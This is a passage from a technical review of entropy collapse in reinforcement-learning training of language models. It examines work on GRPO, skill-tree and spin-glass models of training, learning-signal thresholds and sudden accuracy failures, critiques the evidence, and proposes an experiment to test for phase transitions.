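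A small example shows how competition leads to forgetting. Suppose that questions A, B and C all pass through a node with two exits, where A and B need the left exit and C needs the right. Under GRPO's update rule, the pushes from B and C cancel, leaving A's push to the left. Starting from an even split with η = 0.1, accuracy on C falls from 50% to 10% in about 27 steps. Hu and colleagues observed similar reversals in both CoNet and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, where accuracy on some problems rose and then fell.

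In CoNet, these local contests gradually reshape the whole graph. At around step 20, the walker has found many short, separate routes, which Hu and colleagues call skill islands. By step 50, some have merged into one large group, and by step 800 nearly all have. The result is an inverse tree, in which many questions enter at the branches and nearly certain moves lead them towards a common trunk. New questions attach to the existing tree, which makes the average route longer. This would explain why correct responses in some training runs first get shorter and then longer.

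The inverse tree also explains low entropy. Hu and colleagues count a move as part of the tree if its probability exceeds 0.95. A choice among 40 exits has at most 0.38 nats of entropy when one exit has at least that probability, compared with 3.69 nats when all are equally likely. The same process leads to what they call policy collapse, in which long training reduces the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts. When a question requires a different exit from a frozen node, the model almost never takes it, so training has few successes to reinforce.

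This account doesn't predict a sudden fall in policy entropy, even if each skill appears at a genuine transition. Hu and colleagues suggest that the overall collapse consists of many small ones at different times, which would add up to a gradual decline.

#### How much of the tree comes from the measurement

The original version of the paper rested on the hypothesis that a node in the learned network has about two connections on average, as in a tree. Hu and colleagues confirmed this in CoNet, but their 0.95 cut-off guarantees this result. Since a node's exit probabilities add up to 1, it can have at most one exit above 0.95. A connected group of n nodes therefore has either n − 1 or n connections, and the average number per node lies between 2 − 2/n and 2, whatever training does. The growth of the connected group is still a real finding.

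The walker in CoNet also has no memory of the question. Once walks for two different questions reach the same node, they have the same chance of ending at any given answer, so conflict is unavoidable if the correct answers differ. A language model still has the prompt in its context, which should make such conflicts milder.

A later revision fixes this by replacing the hypothetical nodes with predictive states. Two partial responses belong to the same state if the model assigns the same probabilities, to a fixed precision, to everything that could follow. Partial responses to different questions therefore belong to different states if the question still affects what the model writes next.

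To test this, Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train a transformer with 14,000 parameters on a sliding puzzle with 120 reachable positions and three possible moves. They then counted the predictive states and found about 93% fewer states than decision points for puzzles four moves from the solution, and about 84% fewer for puzzles six moves away. They take this as evidence that the model merges many histories into a few shared states.

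A policy that had simply lost its randomness would give similar figures. If it always solved the four-move puzzles in four moves, the 700 test puzzles would contain 2,800 decision points. With three moves available at each point, there are only 3 + 9 + 27 + 81, or 120, possible sequences of remaining moves, so the reduction would be at least 96%. The same calculation for six moves gives at least 74%. Much of the merging could therefore result from low entropy, and the experiment can't show that merging causes low entropy.

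### Heating and cooling a training run

Hu and colleagues propose a training method for language models called Annealed-RLVR. They interrupt reinforcement learning when competition between skills is strongest, briefly fine-tune the model on correct solutions to problems it rarely solves, and then resume. The method resembles annealing, in which a metal is heated so that its atoms can rearrange and then cooled slowly.

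Hu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. After 100 steps of GRPO, the model attempted each of about 40,000 training problems eight times, then made 52 more attempts at each of the roughly 10,000 it had not yet solved. They collected 3,933 correct responses to problems with a success rate below 10%, fine-tuned the model on those responses for two passes, and returned to GRPO. The table compares the results at step 1,800 with those of ordinary GRPO. For results with more than one attempt per problem, it gives coverage, the share of problems solved at least once.

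| Problems | Attempts | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | Annealed-RLVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 training problems | 1 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| 512 training problems | 128 | 82.2 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Minerva | 1 | 23.9 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| Minerva | 128 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 1 | 20.1 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 64 | 55.9 | 66.2 | 67.7 |

Annealing barely changed single-attempt accuracy, but it raised coverage by 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems from outside the training data, coverage under ordinary GRPO rose from 66.6% to 69.8% by step 200, then fell to 64.4%, while single-attempt accuracy kept improving for most of the run. Coverage in the annealed run never exceeded 69.4% at the reported checkpoints. On these problems, annealing mostly prevented the later loss and did not raise coverage above the earlier peak under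 ordinary GRPO.

According to the theory, the timing of the intervention is crucial because the network is still flexible at step 100 but later becomes brittle. As evidence, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model much later in training. Its performance collapsed, then recovered quickly once reinforcement learning resumed.

However, the two interventions differed in more than their timing. The late one used 798 responses instead of 3,933, included responses from three versions of the model, and used a different rule to choose problems. Its learning rate was also two-thirds higher.

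The CoNet version of the test has a similar flaw. Both interventions raised the probability of moves along a successful route, the early one to at least 10% and the late one to at least 50%. At a frozen node, raising a new exit to 10% leaves up to 90% for the old route, while raising it to 50% leaves at most half, so every question that depends on the old route would fail more often. The late intervention could therefore have caused more damage because it was stronger, even if timing had no effect. A fair test would apply the same intervention at several points in a run.

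### Whether the training landscape is glassy

The term "frustration" was coined for spin glasses, materials whose interactions conflict. Because of these conflicts, spin glasses have a huge number of arrangements that no small change can improve, and they get stuck in one as they cool. If reinforcement learning has a similar landscape, a collapsed model may be trapped at a mediocre solution.

*RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign* (Rubin and Ringel, 2026) examines this possibility in a setting simple enough for proofs. The model reads a sequence of symbols and multiplies them one at a time, using a fixed multiplication table. It writes one token after each symbol and earns a reward only if the last token is the correct product. In the simplest case, with two symbols, the task is to compute the parity of a string of bits, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number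 of ones.

Rubin and Ringel used a lookup table instead of a neural network. In its basic form, each entry gives the next-token probabilities for one combination of current symbol, previous token and position in the sequence. A table that always gives the same token for a given combination corresponds to one arrangement of a spin glass, and the energy of that arrangement is the negative of the table's reward.

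They proved that this basic landscape has no traps when the input symbols are independent and uniformly random, meaning that from any deterministic table, some series of changes to single entries leads to a perfect score without ever lowering the reward. If the table gives the same token for two different running products, later steps treat both products the same way, and some answers will be wrong. But there are as many tokens as there are possible products, so another token must be unused. Changing the entries that would follow the unused token doesn't affect the reward, because no response reaches them. Once those entries are set, the table can be changed to give the unused token for one of the two products.

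Reinforcement learning can still get stuck on such a landscape. A random search that accepted any change that didn't lower the reward reached a perfect score in all 268 runs with separate entries for each position. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients did so in all 100 parity runs but in only 40 of the other 168. It can't adjust entries that no response reaches, because they have no gradient. It also tends to split probability evenly between equally good options instead of settling on one and exploring from there. Randomly resetting 2% of the entries every 10 iterations raised the number of perfect runs out of 60 from 17 to 59 in one task and from 23 to 60 in another.

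Traps appeared when Rubin and Ringel made the model use the same entries at every position, and all 12 random searches in a five-symbol task got stuck below a perfect score. Traps also appeared when each input symbol tended to repeat the one before. About one in eight parity runs settled on a shortcut that ignored one or two of the inputs but still scored 90% or 82%.

These results support Hu and colleagues' idea that sharing creates conflict because a single entry has to serve several purposes. They also limit the spin-glass analogy, since the landscape is not glassy without sharing and a stalled run is not evidence of a trap. Rubin and Ringel leave open whether the more distinctive features of spin-glass theory apply.

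It is unclear which case is closer to a language model. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but it can read the position and the whole prompt. Rubin and Ringel found that a small transformer could reproduce random tables with separate entries. In 159 of 180 steps along the escape routes found by random search, it could also move from one table to the next without losing reward.

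The transformer needed a strong entropy bonus when they trained it from scratch, starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them. With a bonus weight of 0.1 or less, every run scored at chance on sequences of eight symbols. At 0.3, five of eight runs exceeded 95% accuracy on one task and three of eight did so on another, with the policy keeping about 42% of its maximum entropy. That weight is 10 to 100 times larger than usual, and they expect it would damage a pretrained model.

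#### A discontinuous transition in the parity task

Rubin and Ringel did find a phase transition, but a discontinuous one. They considered a distribution over all the deterministic tables for the parity task, in which a table with reward R has a weight proportional to exp(R/τ). Here τ is a temperature, and it corresponds to the weight of the entropy bonus in training. For inputs of length T, there are 2^(4T−2) tables. Almost all of them perform at chance, with a reward of 0.5, and only 2^(T−1) are perfect. The two groups have about the same total weight when

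2^(T−1) · exp(1/τ) = 2^(4T−2) · exp(1/(2τ))

which for long inputs gives a threshold of τ ≈ 1/(6T ln 2). Below the threshold, the perfect tables dominate. Above it, the useless ones win by sheer number.

The change sharpens as T grows. The range of τ over which the average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.6 is 14% of the threshold at T = 10 and 3.4% at T = 40. The CoNet studies lack this finite-size test, in which an experimenter can set the control parameter. The threshold shrinks towards zero for longer inputs, as β\* does under a KL penalty.

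At T = 10, the entropy of this distribution drops from about 26 nats to 6 as τ falls through the threshold. But this entropy measures the spread over tables, and each table is deterministic, so a model that followed any one of them would have zero policy entropy on both sides of the transition.

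## Whether collapse in real training runs is sharp and reversible

The four views predict different results when an experimenter changes a setting, enlarges the system or tries to undo a collapse.

| View | Threshold | Effect of a larger system | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth updates | None | No sharpening | Slow but complete |
| KL penalty as a temperature | One value of β for each prompt | Sharper relative to β\* as responses get longer | Complete once β rises |
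| Sudden transition | A critical strength of amplification | Already sharp in small systems, with a bigger jump for more options | Only after amplification falls below a second, lower threshold |
| Critical learning, then freezing | One for each skill | Sharper onset of each skill | Easy early in training, hard later |

The recovery entry for a sudden transition follows from Truong and Truong's update rule, although they call collapse irreversible.

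### How fast entropy falls

*ReToolSQL* (2026), a project that trains models to write database queries, recorded a typical collapse. With no KL penalty (β = 0), the policy entropy of Gemma 4 E4B fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in 40 steps and then stayed low. The average loss was only 3.4% per step, although the drop looks steep on a graph of the whole run. Applying a KL penalty early in training and then phasing it out slowed the decline. Because β only decreased, the run can't show whether raising it again would have restored the entropy.

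*Scaling Up RL* (2025) compared runs with no penalty (β = 0) and a very weak one (β = 0.0001) and found less collapse with the penalty. Two values of β can't show whether there is a threshold, however, because the runs would differ whether collapse changes smoothly with β or jumps.

A direct test also supports the smooth view. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the covariance formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. The smooth mechanism therefore accounts for nearly all of the change in these runs. But the formula describes how entropy responds to a given update, so it would apply equally to steep and gentle falls. The 44 intervals also come only from runs that did not fail.

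### A threshold in the learning signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculated when this becomes a serious problem. Suppose each of g responses is correct with probability p, and correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones 0. If the group's mean reward is m, the variance of its rewards is m(1 − m). The average of m is p, and the average of m² is p² + p(1 − p)/g. The expected variance within a group is therefore

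p(1 − p) · (g − 1)/g

The chance that all g rewards are the same is

(1 − p)^g + p^g

The learning signal fades gradually as p, the probability of a right answer, falls, though Aphale and Liu describe it as vanishing below a threshold. They set the threshold at p = 0.083, where a group of 8 responses has a 50% chance of being all right or all wrong. That chance is 17% at p = 0.2, 66% at 0.05 and 92% at 0.01. Just below the threshold, almost half of the groups still contain both right and wrong answers.

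Larger groups do not sharpen the change either, so it is a crossover rather than a phase transition. With g responses per group, the threshold success rate is about 0.69/g, so it falls as groups grow, but the relative width of the change stays much the same. With 8 responses, the success rate has to rise 19-fold, from 1.3% to 25%, for the share of uninformative groups to fall from 90% to 10%. With 16 responses it has to rise 20-fold, and with very large groups about 22-fold.

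#### The effect of longer fine-tuning

Aphale and Liu tested the idea by first running supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with 5,000 programming problems, saving five checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps of GRPO with groups of 8 and no KL penalty. The table gives averages over three runs. Entropy is measured only at the start of the response, and the last column is the highest coverage in 10 attempts that each checkpoint reached during GRPO.

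| Passes through the data | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Success rate before GRPO (%) | Peak coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1 | 80.6 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3 | 75.0 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9 | 67.1 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3 | 60.8 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7 | 48.1 |

The version that looked best before GRPO did worst afterwards. This is useful evidence on sharpness because experimenters can set the amount of fine-tuning as a control parameter. Peak coverage fell by 6 to 8 percentage points with each additional pass across the whole range tested. Any jump must have been small or have occurred between the five points measured.

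The size of the effect is less certain. When Aphale and Liu sampled 128 responses per problem instead of 20, coverage after GRPO was 59.7% for the lightest fine-tuning and 55.3% for the heaviest, a gap of 4 points instead of 32. Some of the difference between the two gaps may come from comparing final with peak results. The number of samples alone shouldn't cause it, because their coverage estimator is unbiased at both sample sizes.

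The threshold also leaves part of the decline unexplained. All five versions started above 8.3%, and the most heavily fine-tuned started furthest above it. In one run of that version, the success rate fell from 18.7% to 8.5% in the first 50 steps and to 2.0% by step 200, so most of the decline came before the run crossed the threshold. A missing learning signal alone would leave the policy roughly unchanged. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimizer and weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights, did further damage.

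That run also partly recovered without any change of settings, so its low-coverage state was not a trap. Coverage rose from 17.6% at step 200 to 33.1% at step 400, even though about 85% of groups should have carried no signal at the low point.

Starting far above the threshold did not guarantee success. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned another version with label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over the vocabulary. This version began GRPO with a success rate of 60%, seven times the threshold, but its peak coverage was only 21.4%, the worst in the study. By contrast, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B started at 35% to 41% and improved slightly at every depth of fine-tuning. The average success rate is a crude guide because the formula applies to each problem separately. A model that always solves a fifth of its problems and never solves the rest has an average of 20%, but all its groups are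 uninformative.

### Sudden failures late in training

Accuracy can change much more abruptly than entropy. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports that when Qwen and Phi models were trained, their accuracy often rose for a long time and then dropped suddenly. This happened with GRPO, with two related algorithms, and with added penalties for moving away from the reference policy.

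They attribute the drop to a loss of strategies. They define two responses as belonging to the same strategy if updates affect them alike, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. On a set of math problems, responses that used the same solution method were much more closely linked in this way than responses that used different methods.

Two theorems make up the argument:

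- As long as a run has not collapsed, training concentrates nearly all the probability for each problem on one strategy.
- A model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy. On a test of N problems with accuracy P, the minimum is roughly 2N^P, if different problems rarely share an answer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that training eventually removes strategies the model needs and accuracy collapses, but both theorems can hold without any collapse. The minimum number of strategies the model needs is a total over the whole test, while their definition counts strategies separately for each problem. For 500 problems and an accuracy of 80%, the minimum is about 290, and a model with only one strategy per problem still has 500 in total.

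Huang and colleagues also argue that so much concentration would require changing the policy more than their approximations allow. If so, at least one approximation must fail, but that doesn't imply that accuracy falls. Neither theorem gives a setting at which the outcome changes abruptly.

According to a third theorem, a KL penalty can't prevent concentration if one strategy's reward advantage is large enough compared with β. A strategy with a 25% share under the reference policy needs an advantage of about 4β to reach a 95% share and 5.7β to reach 99%. Its share rises along the same smooth curve as in the temperature view.

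#### The Mirrored Entanglement Index

Huang and colleagues propose an early warning based on how alike the responses in a group are. For each response i, they compute a vector v(i), which describes how its log-probability would change if the logits changed. The Mirrored Entanglement Index is

MEI = ‖Σ v(i)‖² / Σ ‖v(i)‖²

The index is 1 when the vectors point in unrelated directions, because the cross terms cancel, and 16 when all 16 responses in a group are identical. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal value for models before reinforcement learning.

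The alarm is very sensitive. With 16 vectors of equal length, an index of 1.013 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.0009, where 1 means the same direction. The alarm therefore detects a slight departure from the starting model but gives little indication of how close the run is to failure. In GRPO training, the index crossed the alarm level early, then surged shortly before accuracy fell. Huang and colleagues report this order but not the lead time in steps. An engineer would need the lead time and the rate of false alarms to know when to stop a run.

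The link between strategies and failure has better support. Huang and colleagues' own method, Mesh Learning, prompts the model to try several solution approaches and penalizes any that grows faster than the others. It kept the index low and prevented the drop in accuracy. With it, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best alternative. Prompting without the penalty brought little or no improvement.

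#### How gradual change can produce a cliff

One of Huang and colleagues' examples suggests that the suddenness has a simpler cause, the limit on response length. A collapsed model solved a physics problem correctly, then kept rechecking its answer without finishing. Training software cuts off such responses at a fixed length and usually gives them no credit.

Suppose a model has found the answer and has room for 80 more rounds of checking. If it starts another round with probability 0.95 each time, it runs out of room before answering in about 2% of attempts. That rises to 45% at a probability of 0.99 and 92% at 0.999. A small, steady increase in this probability could therefore sharply reduce accuracy within a short stretch of training.

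These failures don't always involve low entropy. In runs where entropy rose as the reward collapsed, *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* found that training became more stable when the updates predicted to raise entropy the most were suppressed, while suppressing those predicted to lower it the most made the reward collapse sooner. A sudden drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that entropy undergoes a transition.

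### Whether larger models collapse more sharply

Comparisons between models show no clear trend with size. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) rewarded four models for short responses or low entropy, without checking their answers. In most runs accuracy improved and then collapsed, generally later in models that started out better at mathematics. But the models differed in family and previous training as well as size. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, the only two models of different sizes from the same family, reached peak accuracy within about five steps of each other.

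*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models of three sizes with a learned reward and found that size had an irregular effect. The 2.8-billion-parameter model deteriorated badly at a distance from its reference policy that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without doing so.

Neither study is a finite-size scaling test, since both show when a run fails, not how abruptly settled entropy responds to a setting.

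Research on grokking offers a closer model. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, like hours on a clock. It treated the modulus as the system's size and predicted an exponent for how quickly the transition should narrow as the modulus increased. Across 350 runs, the learning curves for different moduli lined up best when rescaled with an exponent close to the predicted one. The curves were still plotted against training time, so the study shows how to test whether a transition sharpens with system size, but not how to do so for a setting that an experimenter can hold fixed.

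### Lost solutions that remain within reach

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used the puzzle Countdown to study what a model loses when its range of solutions narrows. In Countdown, the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A computer can list every valid solution, so they could measure the share the model found. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO developed. Between steps 50 and 275, single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of valid solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

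Most of the change was in how the model began its solutions. Zhou and Li compared the probability of valid solutions under the models from steps 25 and 275. By step 275, each token before the first arithmetic operation had become about 90 times less likely on average, while each token after it had become only 1.3 times less likely. A public series of GRPO models showed the same pattern.

They then gave the step-275 model only the opening of a solution, a first number and an operation such as "4 ×". The model produced a valid solution with that opening 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint. Part of this increase is automatic because the hint fixes the opening, but the share of responses with any valid solution also rose, from 6.0% to 26.1%.

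The model could still succeed with openings it had stopped using. Zhou and Li identified 28 openings that appeared at step 50 but never appeared in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the step-275 model succeeded 52.9% of the time and the step-50 model 47.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

In practice, such a loss can look permanent. The step-275 model failed 2,048 times in a row on each of 33 puzzles that the step-50 model had solved. Its success rate on each is therefore probably below 0.15%, so at most about one in 43 groups of 16 responses would contain a correct answer. Yet when Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into its failed attempts, it succeeded 17.6% of the time. Further training would be slow even without a second stable state, because the model rarely samples the right opening.

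Zhou and Li also tried to restore the lost variety directly. The table gives results for 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Valid solutions found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-275 model | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 26.4 | 12.7 |
| Blending in weights from step 50 | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Half of the attempts from the step-50 model | 16.1 | 21.1 |

Blending the two sets of weights in nine of the later layers raised the share of solutions found by about 4 percentage points, a relative increase of more than a third, with no loss of accuracy. The recovery is partial, since the share had fallen by 22.6 points during training. The result also does not test hysteresis, because blending uses a saved checkpoint, which contains information about the earlier state. A test would change a setting and check whether further training restores that state.

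#### Training after a collapse

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) comes closer to testing reversal. It first rewarded models for measures of their own confidence, which caused entropy to collapse, then switched to GRPO with checked answers for 40 steps. On the sudden-transition view, this switch should reduce amplification because it removes a reward for likely outputs.

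The outcome depended on how far the collapse had gone. Models with an entropy of about 0.13 recovered gradually. With one of the confidence rewards, the collapsed model reached 14.8% accuracy, compared with 15.1% for a run that switched before the collapse. In the most extreme case, where entropy had fallen to about 0.08, accuracy briefly reached 13.9% and then slipped to 12.9%. This could mean that the run had collapsed too far to recover, or equally that 40 steps were too few, since every view allows recovery to be slow.

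Other results are harder to interpret. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that agents did not recover after the reward that caused their collapse had faded to zero, even though their entropy rose again. Hu and colleagues found that early fine-tuning helped and late fine-tuning did harm, but the two interventions also differed in strength.

### An experiment that could settle the question

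No published study appears to have raised and lowered a training setting for a language model while letting entropy settle at each value, or to have measured whether the change in entropy sharpens with size. Countdown would be a good task for both because researchers could track entropy over solutions as well as tokens.

The upper clipping limit is a promising control parameter. Park and colleagues showed that clipping can raise or lower entropy, and in Jin and colleagues' runs entropy collapsed at a limit of 20% but rose at 28%. The balance point should lie somewhere between them. With a three-billion-parameter model and β = 0, the experiment could proceed as follows:

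1. Train at 13 fixed limits, from 18% to 30%, with eight random seeds at each. Continue every run until its entropy changes by less than 2% over 500 steps, and record the final value.
2. Start new runs at 30%, lower the limit one point at a time to 18%, then raise it again, waiting for entropy to settle at each stop. Repeat with stops four times as long to see whether any gap between the two paths survives.
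3. Repeat the upward path with groups of 128 responses instead of 16. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in 12% of the larger groups but only 1.6% of the smaller ones. If the larger groups allow the model to recover, a shortage of samples was holding it back.
4. Repeat the fixed-limit runs with 250, 1,000 and 4,000 training puzzles, and compare how much the average entropy varies between seeds.

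The number of puzzles is a reasonable measure of size because a collective transition requires many puzzles to collapse together. Suppose each puzzle near the balance point is equally likely to settle at 0.02 or 0.40 nats. If the puzzles settle independently, the standard deviation of average entropy across seeds will be about 0.006 nats with 1,000 puzzles and 0.003 with 4,000. If they all settle together, it will be 0.19 nats regardless of the number of puzzles. Multiplying the variance of average entropy by the number of puzzles gives the equivalent of susceptibility in physics, so how its peak grows with the number of puzzles would distinguish a crossover from either kind of transition.

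There would be 312 fixed-limit runs, slightly fewer than in the grokking study, but each would take far more compute. Testing the temperature view requires a separate sweep of β. If that view is right, then on a puzzle that the reference policy solves 1% of the time, the settled success rate should pass one half at β = 0.218, whether β is rising or falling.

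## Whether entropy is the right quantity to track

A jump in policy entropy would count as a phase transition only if entropy distinguishes the two phases, as density does for water and steam. Testing this requires identifying a run's phase without using entropy, because the test is circular if "collapsed" simply means "low in entropy". Entropy has to predict something else about the run, such as how many problems the model solves or whether it can still learn.

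### Models that work with almost no entropy

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters. One of them, a GRPO variant called GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The table compares its final models with those from ordinary GRPO on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. "Coverage" is again the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. "Strategies kept" is the effective number of valid solution approaches, compared with the model before training. The effective number is the exponential of strategy-level entropy, so four equally common approaches count as four.

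| Model | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) | Strategies kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, before training | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| 3 billion, GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| 7 billion, before training | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| 7 billion, GTPO | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

GTPO's models have near-zero entropy but are nearly as accurate as GRPO's, so entropy is a poor order parameter for accuracy. It may be a better one for variety, because GTPO's models have coverage 7.4 and 3.4 percentage points lower than GRPO's and kept fewer strategies than the models from any other method. The study used one random seed and one family of models, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

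One run in the same study, the Clip-Cov run mentioned earlier, did fail. The seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 (72.8% according to a table in the paper) to 0.2% at step 4,000. As responses hit the length limit, the share that gave a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

Once nearly all responses failed, the advantages were almost all zero. Clip-Cov's safeguard then stopped working too, because it selects tokens by a score that includes the advantage as a factor. This left the run with almost no signal that could help it recover. Why the responses grew so long is unclear. Response length and the share of finished answers are more direct indicators of this kind of failure than entropy, because a model can reach the length limit at high or low entropy.

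### Training on coin flips

The six methods differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show whether entropy itself affects performance. To address this, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with β = 0 and gave every response a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, whether it was right or wrong. They ran this training several times with clipping and several times without it.

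A reward set by coin flip is unrelated to how likely the response was, so the covariance formula predicts no average change in entropy. In the experiments, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Chen and colleagues explain the rise with a more precise calculation, which shows that in a choice between two options, unclipped random updates raise entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability above about 0.82, and lower it otherwise. In most positions, a language model gives its top choice at least that probability.

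Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with entropy. Accuracy on MATH500 often improved as entropy rose without clipping, and sometimes declined with clipping. But a stronger model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, also improved with clipping. When given harder problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated in accuracy without improving much. The researchers concluded that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal link.

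This shows that lower entropy is neither always better nor always worse. Entropy could still have an effect, because clipping also limits the size of updates. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. The source of the gains is also unclear, since a coin-flip reward doesn't favor correct responses on average.

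### Runs in which entropy rises out of control

High entropy does not always mean healthy exploration. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the DAPO team's higher upper clipping limit. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it stayed high and volatile, while accuracy levelled off.

The model's wording at its most uncertain positions became less varied during this "entropy explosion". Early in training, those positions often held words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 "so" and "let" dominated. Wu and colleagues traced most of the entropy growth to responses with negative advantages, which fits the earlier point that penalizing likely tokens spreads probability out. Their remedy makes GRPO learn only from the rare right answers on hard problems, which it rewards, and the remaining wrong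 answers on easy problems, which it penalizes. This kept entropy steady, and accuracy continued to improve.

Entropy can also rise when training fails outright, as it did in the runs from *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* mentioned earlier. This happened in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the researchers had chosen settings known to collapse, so the results don't show how often failure comes with rising entropy.

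The same rise in entropy can happen repeatedly in agents, which use tools over many steps. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained models to do simulated household tasks and to shop on a simulated website. Entropy fell while the models learned the required format, then surged, subsided and surged again. They attribute the surges to the model representing right and wrong attempts similarly, so that penalizing a wrong attempt also makes right ones less likely.

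During the surges, the models repeated sentences more often and chose product features that did not appear on the page. Li and colleagues found that such behaviors could persist and accumulate across cycles. Two moments in a run can therefore have the same entropy even though the model shows more of these behaviors at the later one. This is a problem for using entropy as an order parameter, because an order parameter's value has to be enough to identify the phase.

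### What an average over tokens hides

Policy entropy averages over right and wrong responses. If a model is right with probability p, then for a given problem

average entropy = p · (average for right responses) + (1 − p) · (average for wrong responses)

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, wrong responses had higher token entropy than right ones for all six methods at both model sizes. This was also true when comparing right and wrong answers to the same questions, and the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 cases. Suppose right responses average 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.5. If the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, average entropy falls from 0.44 to 0.26 nats, even though the entropy of each kind of response stays the same.

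#### Branching tokens

The average also combines positions where the model has a real choice with many more where it has almost none. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured entropy at more than a million positions in responses by Qwen3-8B. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, while the top 20% exceeded 0.672 nats, nearly that of an even choice between two options. The top fifth therefore contributes at least 0.134 nats to the average, and the bottom half at most 0.005.

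Many of the high-entropy tokens are words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", which can send the reasoning in a new direction. To test their importance, Wang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature separately for these branching tokens and for the rest. Accuracy fell more when they lowered the temperature at the branching tokens than when they lowered it elsewhere. Raising it also worked much better at the branching tokens, since raising it elsewhere could produce nonsense.

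They then trained models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.8% when it learned from all tokens. An eight-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way, but did much worse when trained only on the other 80%.

Qwen3-8B had already gone through reasoning training, but the uneven pattern seems to come from pretraining. When Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter base model, 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same before and after, and most of the change in entropy occurred at those positions. That run used the higher clipping limit, and entropy at the branching tokens increased, so it shows where entropy changes but is not an example of collapse.

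A model can lose important choices while its average token entropy barely changes. Suppose a 1,000-token response contains three decisions about strategy, each an even choice between two options, so there are eight possible approaches. If the model comes to make the same three choices every time, only one approach is left, but average entropy falls by just 0.002 nats, which is too small to notice on a training curve that starts at 0.37 nats.

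Raising entropy everywhere is a crude remedy for the same reason. In *DyJR* (2026), GRPO averaged 29.7% accuracy on six benchmarks with an entropy bonus and 29.8% without it. Training that also drew on recent successful responses reached 34.1%. But the comparison covers only one setting of the bonus, and Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus did slightly better than plain GRPO.

#### Connectives and content

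Even at a branching token, entropy can reflect a choice of wording. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the vocabulary into content and connectives such as "wait" and "thus", with formatting tokens counted among the connectives. If the next token is a connective with probability s, its entropy is exactly

H = H(connective or content) + s · H(which connective) + (1 − s) · H(which content)

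Suppose s is 0.5, so the next token is equally likely to be a connective or a content token. If there are eight equally likely connectives and only one possible content token, the total entropy is 1.73 nats. If training leaves only one possible connective, entropy drops to 0.69 nats, even though the distribution over content tokens hasn't changed.

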